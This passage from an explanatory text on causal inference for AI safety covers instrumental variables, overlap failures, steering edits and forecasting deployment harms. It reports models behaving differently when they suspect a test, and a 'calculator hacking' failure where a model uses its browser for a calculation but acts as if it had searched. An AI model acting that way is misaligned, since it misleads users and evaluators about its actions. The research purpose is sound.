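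This comparison selects questions by what the model wrote, which the edit can affect. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the comparison only to compare conditions on the same questions. Mentions of a test after an edit led them to drop only four question-and-seed pairs, so this selection was mild. They dropped many more because of mentions in the unedited run. If hidden suspicion causes both mentions and refusals, the remaining unedited runs had less suspicion than usual and so fewer refusals, which would make the measured fall in refusals too small. But a single run without a mention doesn't show that a question never prompts awareness, and under the random edits the model mentioned a test in 5–9% of runs on these same questions.

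To find the other path, the researchers estimated a direction in the model's activations that separates refusals from compliance. They then repeated the edit while restoring each layer's output along this direction. When they edited 10,000 neurons, refusals across all the SorryBench questions fell from 59.7% to 54.0% under the plain edit, but only to 57.3% with the refusal component restored. Across three sizes of edit, that component accounted for 48–57% of the fall. Other changes in runs that had contained no mention of a test accounted for 39–47%.

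Unstated awareness could account for some of this remainder. The edit lowered the score of a probe for unstated awareness, even before the model began to reason. But editing 30,000 random neurons lowered that score about 54% as much, so the score partly reflects general disturbance to the model. Without a reliable measure of total awareness, nobody can calculate how much the edit changed it, which is the denominator the Wald ratio needs.

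It is also unclear whether the refusal component is a leak. The same neurons carry information about tests and push the model towards refusal. If their activity is part of awareness, that push may be how awareness causes refusals, and preserving it removes part of the effect. If the neurons combine two unrelated functions, the push is a separate path. The results can't distinguish between these cases, and they concern only one model.

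### Testing an instrument

The questions without stated awareness are an example of a general test. If an instrument can't change the treatment in some group, it shouldn't change the outcome there either. In the chat service, some users may have an old version of the app that shows the notice but lacks safe mode. If harm among them falls by 0.5 points, the notice has a direct effect. If the notice affects both groups equally, the analyst can subtract that amount from the 1.5 points for everyone else, which gives the corrected −2.

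Negative controls offer other tests. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, surveyed highly cited studies in five leading economics journals and found that 51% of those with instruments used some falsification test. Most of these tests used a negative control outcome. For the chat service, the harm rate in the month before the service changed the default would be a suitable negative control outcome. If the groups' rates differed by more than chance would produce, that would suggest faulty randomisation. This test wouldn't reveal the leak through the notice, because nobody had seen the notice yet.

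A less common test uses a variable that resembles the instrument but can't affect the treatment. Danieli and colleagues describe a study that used American wheat production as an instrument for food aid to estimate the effect of aid on conflict. Weather affects both wheat and oranges, but the United States doesn't send oranges as food aid. If orange production is associated with conflict, the weather may affect conflict other than through food aid.

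Analysts using this test have to control for wheat production. Orange production rises and falls with wheat production, so if aid affects conflict, orange production will be associated with conflict even when wheat is a perfect instrument. Only 24% of the surveyed studies that used this kind of test reported controlling for the instrument. With enough data, the others would reject valid instruments.

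For a staggered rollout of a filter, the date on which each region received an unrelated redesign could serve as a negative control for the filter's rollout date. The same engineers may have scheduled both, so the analyst would check whether the redesign date predicts harm among regions that received the filter at the same time. The redesign itself must not affect harm. Danieli and colleagues add that a test can also fail because the regression has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relation is curved, so they recommend repeating it with more flexible models.

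### When exclusion is in doubt

An analyst who can't rule out a leak can still report a range. Let g be the average direct effect of the instrument on the outcome. Then

```
complier effect  =  (difference in outcomes − g) / first stage
```

If the notice directly lowers harm by between 0 and 0.5 points, the effect of safe mode is between −3 and −2 points. For the reminder, with a total difference of −0.6 points and a first stage of 0.05, the same uncertainty gives a range from −12 to −2 points. These ranges don't include sampling error. The estimated effect would fall to zero with a leak of 1.5 points for the default or 0.6 points for the reminder.

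Sometimes the analyst knows only the direction of a leak. Manski and Pepper introduced monotone instrumental variables in 2000 for such cases. As *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* explains, they replace an equality between groups with a weaker inequality:

```
usual instrument:      E[Y(a) | Z = 1]  =  E[Y(a) | Z = 0]
monotone instrument:   E[Y(a) | Z = 1]  ≤  E[Y(a) | Z = 0]
```

If the notice can only make users more careful, g is zero or negative, so safe mode lowers harm among compliers by at most 3 points. Safe mode could still be useless or even harmful, because the notice might account for the whole reduction. If the analyst also assumes that safe mode never causes harm, its effect lies between −3 and 0 points. To show that safe mode has any effect, the developer would need a bound on the notice's effect, which it could get by sending the same notice to a random group of users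 without changing their default.

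## Common support

An instrument can't identify the effect of safe mode on users who would turn it off under any default, because none of them ever use it. Other methods have the same problem whenever all units of some kind receive the same treatment. This is called a failure of common support, or positivity. It occurs, for example, when a service filters every risky conversation.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

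Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two causes of such a gap. In a structural (or deterministic) failure, some units could not have received one of the treatments. In a chance (or stochastic) failure, they could have received either, but those in the sample all happened to receive the same one. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives a medical example of a structural failure: under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so a larger registry would not fill the gap.

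A group may contain no untreated people by chance or because its members could not go untreated, and the same data can be consistent with both explanations. Zivich and colleagues present a sample of 246 people, divided into four groups by two yes-or-no variables, in which all 15 members of one group received the treatment. If each member had a 1% chance of going untreated, a group of that size would contain no untreated people 86% of the time. The group would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one untreated person. An epidemiologist has to use background knowledge to decide which explanation is right, whereas a developer can usually read the filter's code.

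A chance gap is a problem of estimation, which more data can solve, while a structural gap is a problem of identification.

### The riskiest 5% of traffic

Suppose the invented chat service always filters the riskiest 5% of its conversations and filters a random half of the others. These are the invented harm rates:

| Conversations | Share of traffic | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 5% | 8% | h (unknown) |
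| All others | 95% | 1.5% | 3% |

The average effect of the filter, in percentage points, is

```
0.95 × (1.5 − 3)  +  0.05 × (8 − h)   =   −1.025 − 0.05 h
```

The logs contain no information about h, which could be anything from 0 to 100. Without further assumptions, the effect could therefore be anywhere from −1.0 to −6.0 points.

A regression will still produce a single number, because its formula supplies a value for h. A linear regression with one filter effect assumes that the filter lowers harm by 1.5 points everywhere, which makes h 9.5% and the overall effect −1.5 points. A logistic regression assumes that the filter multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor everywhere, which makes h 15% and the overall effect −1.8 points. Both models reproduce the three known rates exactly, so no test of fit can distinguish them. With ten million conversations, each model's 95% interval would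 be only about ±0.02 points, and the two intervals would be far apart. Neither interval includes uncertainty about h.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that extrapolating in this way is valid if the filter has the same effect on all conversations. But "the same effect" means something different in each of the two regressions, and a filter is most likely to work unusually well or badly on the riskiest conversations.

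More flexible models don't solve the problem. Zivich and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate the probability of treatment in their sample. When they required at least ten people in each final branch, the estimates were close to those of a simple logistic model. With a minimum of five, the forest could estimate a probability of zero for a treatment in the group of 15, and the weighting formula then divided by zero. That error at least makes the gap in the data visible, which is easy to miss with smoother models.

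### Why text leaves so little overlap

Adjusting for more of a conversation makes exchangeability more plausible, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. D'Amour and colleagues studied this trade-off under strict overlap, a condition that keeps the propensity score at least η away from 0 and 1:

```
η  ≤  P(A = 1 | X)  ≤  1 − η
```

This limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. For two groups of equal size and p independent features, each with a standard deviation of at most s,

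```
average difference in means  ≤  (s / √p) × √( 1 / (η(1 − η))  −  4 )
```

For yes-or-no features, s is at most 0.5. If η is 0.1 and there are 100 such features, their frequencies can differ between the groups by at most 13 percentage points on average. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1.3 points. The limit is looser if the features are strongly correlated, as many text features are.

Small differences add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 400 independent features appears in 60% of filtered conversations and 50% of unfiltered ones. None of them is a good predictor by itself, but together they would let the best possible classifier tell whether the filter ran in 97.8% of conversations. D'Amour and colleagues prove that

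```
share of units with a score between η and 1 − η   ≤   (1 − accuracy) / η
```

so at most 22% of these conversations can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. The actual share in this example is about 7%.

If the filter's decision is known to depend only on a logged risk score and chance, the analyst can adjust for the score alone, and so needs overlap only in the score.

There is no overlap when the treatment is a property of the text itself. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) uses the example of whether a polite email gets a faster response than a rude one. The email's topic may affect both its tone and the response time, so the analyst wants to adjust for the text. But the text also reveals the tone, as it did with Feldman and colleagues' civil comments, so the propensity score is always 0 or 1.

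Gui and Veitch address the lack of overlap by discarding the part of the text that reveals the tone and nothing else of importance. They train a model to predict each email's outcome twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for these two predictions. A polite email and a rude one can have the same pair of predictions, so overlap becomes possible again, and the analyst can check whether it holds. The method changes the estimand to the effect of tone on emails that had the tone in question, holding fixed any content that depends on both the tone and the topic.

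Gui and Veitch tested their method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. A model of the outcome alone, which extrapolates across the gap in common support, gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect 0% to 2% of the time, depending on the setting. Their method's intervals contained it 57% to 87% of the time, still below the intended 95%.

Gui and Veitch also applied both methods to real consumer complaints about financial services. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. Their method estimated that politeness raised the chance of a response in that time by 20.0 points, with an interval of 17.1 to 22.9. The outcome model gave a similar estimate of 19.5 points, with an interval of 19.1 to 19.9, but given the simulations, such a narrow interval is not believable.

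Logs from AI agents have even less overlap, because a new policy may differ from the old one at every step. If the old agent would make the same choice as the new one 80% of the time at each step, only about 1% of logged 20-step tasks would match the new agent's choices throughout. Frauen and colleagues note that changing how an agent retrieves documents may produce sets of documents that appear nowhere in the logs. They list identification under weak overlap as an open question for choosing prompts and other texts too, since a service has usually tried each text in only a narrow range of contexts.

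### Checking for overlap

Analysts usually check common support by drawing a histogram of propensity scores for each group. In the invented logs, about a tenth of the filtered conversations have a score of exactly 1, and no unfiltered conversations have that score. Many analysts skip this check. A review of intensive care studies, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, found that 54 of 79 studies neither mentioned positivity nor reported checking it.

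The histogram's accuracy depends on the propensity model. A logistic regression never predicts a probability of exactly 1, so a structural gap can appear in the histogram as a group of high scores. For Zivich and colleagues' group of 15 treated people, a logistic model without an interaction estimates the probability of treatment at about 94%.

Another check tests whether a prediction interpolates between known cases or extrapolates beyond them. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a version by King and Zeng, which requires every treated unit to lie within the convex hull of the untreated units, and vice versa. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This requirement is hard to meet with even a moderate number of variables, so the test would fail for almost any detailed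 description of a text.

Effective sample size measures how much precision an analyst loses by weighting some units more than others. For weights w,

```
effective sample size  =  (Σ w)² / Σ w²
```

Suppose the service has 100,000 conversations and starts leaving a random 1% of the 5,000 riskiest unfiltered. The unfiltered group then has 50 risky conversations with a weight of 100 each and 47,500 others with a weight of 2 each. Its effective sample size is about 14,500, less than a third of the 47,550 conversations in it.

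The effective sample size can be at its maximum even when there is a complete gap. Before the service made any exceptions, all 47,500 unfiltered conversations had a weight of 2, so the effective sample size was also 47,500. Missing conversations have no weights, so they don't lower it. The sum of the weights does show the gap. It should be close to 100,000, the total number of conversations, but is only 95,000.

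### What each remedy estimates

Most remedies replace the original estimand with one that the data can support:

| Remedy | Result, in points | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | −1.5 | Effect on the other 95% of conversations |
| Overlap weights | −1.5 | Effect on conversations that could go either way |
| A different comparison | −1.4 | Filtering everything, compared with filtering only the riskiest 5% |
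| Bounds | −6.0 to −1.0 | Effect on all conversations |
| Bounds, if the filter never causes harm | −6.0 to −1.4 | Effect on all conversations |

Trimming drops conversations that have no comparison. The estimate is valid for the conversations that remain, but it leaves out the ones where the service most needs a filter. With detailed data, trimming may drop nearly all conversations, as in the example with 400 features.

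Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, proposed overlap weights as a less abrupt alternative. Each unit's weight is its probability of receiving the opposite treatment:

```
filtered conversations:      weight = 1 − P(A = 1 | X)
unfiltered conversations:    weight = P(A = 1 | X)
```

No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual conversations can't dominate the result. Li and colleagues show that, in large samples, these weights give the smallest variance among a broad class of weights that balance the two groups. The regression in the earlier confounding example, which gave an estimate of −3.4 points, implicitly used the same weighting.

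Overlap weighting reduces variance by giving little weight to units whose treatment is nearly certain. If the riskiest conversations make up 5% of traffic and the service leaves 1% of them unfiltered, the whole group gets only about 0.2% of the total weight. The estimate therefore discards most of the information the service gained by leaving some of those conversations unfiltered.

Changing the comparison is often the most useful remedy. Zivich and colleagues point out that an analyst can compare plans that never require the missing treatment. A service that will always filter its riskiest conversations only needs to know the effect of extending the filter to the rest, which doesn't depend on h. That effect can be identified from the logs as 0.95 × −1.5, or about −1.4 points.

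Bounds answer the original question with a range instead of a single number, and that range can be enough to make a decision. Even in the worst case, the filter lowers overall harm by 1.0 point, so a developer who cares only about harm has enough information to keep it. Within the riskiest group, however, the effect could be anything from +8 to −92 points, so the bounds give almost no information about whether the filter works there. Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds. If a developer is confident that no more than 30% of conversations in this group would go wrong without the filter, the overall effect is between −2.5 and −1.0 points.

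### Leaving risky conversations unfiltered

A service can create the missing comparison by randomly exempting some of its riskiest conversations from the filter. Suppose the true value of h is 16%. Exempting 1% of the 5,000 riskiest conversations would cause about four more harmful replies and let the service estimate the overall effect to within about half a percentage point. The 50 exempted conversations would account for almost 90% of the variance in that estimate.

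| Evidence about the riskiest 5% | Extra harmful replies | 95% interval around −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random exceptions | 4 | ±0.5 |
| 250 random exceptions | 20 | ±0.3 |
| Human labels for 500 drafts | 0 | ±0.2 |

Whether four harmful replies are acceptable depends on what they contain. Four insults are far less serious than four sets of instructions for making a weapon, and the people harmed may not have agreed to the experiment. A service could limit exceptions to mild categories of harm, to adults who have consented, or to requests that score just above the threshold. Each limit makes the experiment easier to justify but narrows the estimand, which will still exclude the most dangerous requests. An experiment is also hard to defend if no plausible result would change what the service does.

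The last row of the table is possible because the filter acts on a draft the model has already written. The service can keep the blocked drafts and have people label a random sample. If 80 of 500 are harmful, h is about 16%, and no user has received any of them. For this question, the labels are safer and more precise than the exceptions, though the reviewers have to read the harmful drafts and the service has to store them.

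A developer can test a new filter the same way before launch, by running it alongside the existing one and recording what it would block without letting it act, so users keep their existing protection. Both methods identify only the effect on the immediate reply. They can't show whether a blocked user would have rephrased the request, gone to another service or given up, because the user never experiences the alternative.

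The same conflict between safety and evidence arises with unreleased models. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that letting a new model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast, so they simulate the systems instead.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Support can also fail inside a model. An ablation or a steering vector may produce activations that no ordinary input produces. This is a problem if a researcher wants to use the edit to learn how the unedited model works. A developer who only wants to know how the edited model behaves can ignore the problem, since they can run that model as often as needed.

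*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple geometric example to show how combining natural values can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, and a researcher takes the horizontal coordinate from one point and the vertical coordinate from another. Combining (r, 0) with (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. The combination doesn't occur naturally even though each value does. Similarly, a log can contain risky conversations and unfiltered conversations but no risky unfiltered ones.

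Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of edit, including adding the average difference between two classes (many steering vectors are such differences). In all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid. A difference doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on the later layers.

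They also constructed a small network in which the difference does matter. It answers "A" if the total activity of three units is above zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each class. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to the B inputs, which should turn them into A:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
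| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the edit had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit has the intended effect in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "C", that the unedited network would not give. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real models behave like this.

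Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under standard assumptions about how developers initialise and train a model, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches the activation from any prompt is zero. The possible prompts form a countable set, so their activations are only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point almost never produces another.

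An exact match is such a strict standard that even a vector too weak to change a single word would normally fail it, so the theorem can't separate harmful edits from harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues' experiments are more informative about how far steered activations are from natural ones. The researchers used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. In three small models, it recovered the original prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, and the closest match was far away. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, which produced the model's ordinary behaviour. The search covered only prompts of the same length, and the researchers leave open how close a natural activation might come.

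Stronger edits push activations further from their usual region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a gradual loss of general ability as steering increases this distance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the shift as one of several possible reasons why steering sometimes produces incoherent text. In ablation, the same shift is one form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Huang acknowledges that it may account for part of the effect of zeroing attention heads.

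Coherent text doesn't prove that an edit stayed within the normal range, since the small network gave the expected answers even outside it. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and testing the edit in several contexts. They also trained one kind of edit with a penalty for distance from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edit less accurate. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating unusual pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

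### Test prompts and deployment

A safety test can support a claim about deployment only if it covers what users do there:

```
P(x appears in the test) > 0      for every x that occurs in deployment
```

Here x is everything the model responds to, including earlier messages and tool results. If 5% of deployment consists of situations that the test never includes, the overall harm rate remains uncertain by 5 percentage points even if the test measures the rest perfectly.

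Williams and colleagues improve coverage by starting from real conversations. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If the existing model also writes new replies to the same messages, the difference between the two sets of replies is the causal effect on the next reply of switching models.

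The researchers compared forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Difficult prompts are useful for finding failures but provide little information about how often those failures will occur.

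For GPT-5.4, the simulations did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

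To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own conversations and to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Any difference between these two sets of replies must come from a change in what users wrote. Any difference between GPT-5.4's new and original replies to its own conversations must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, and without it no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The sample therefore covered users' messages fairly well, but not the conditions in which the model answered them.

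Such conditions are harder to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Another model was used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. At first, it labeled the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

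Realistic conversations also made the tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These older data were a weak substitute for the logs. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the forecasts still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing.

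Some gaps in coverage arise by chance. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and using weights to correct for the oversampling. This would help with rare failures that past conversations can trigger.

Other gaps are structural, meaning that a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fill them. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so it can be used to forecast results for the excluded groups only by assuming that they resemble everyone else. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as operate a new tool, old conversations contain no requests for it.
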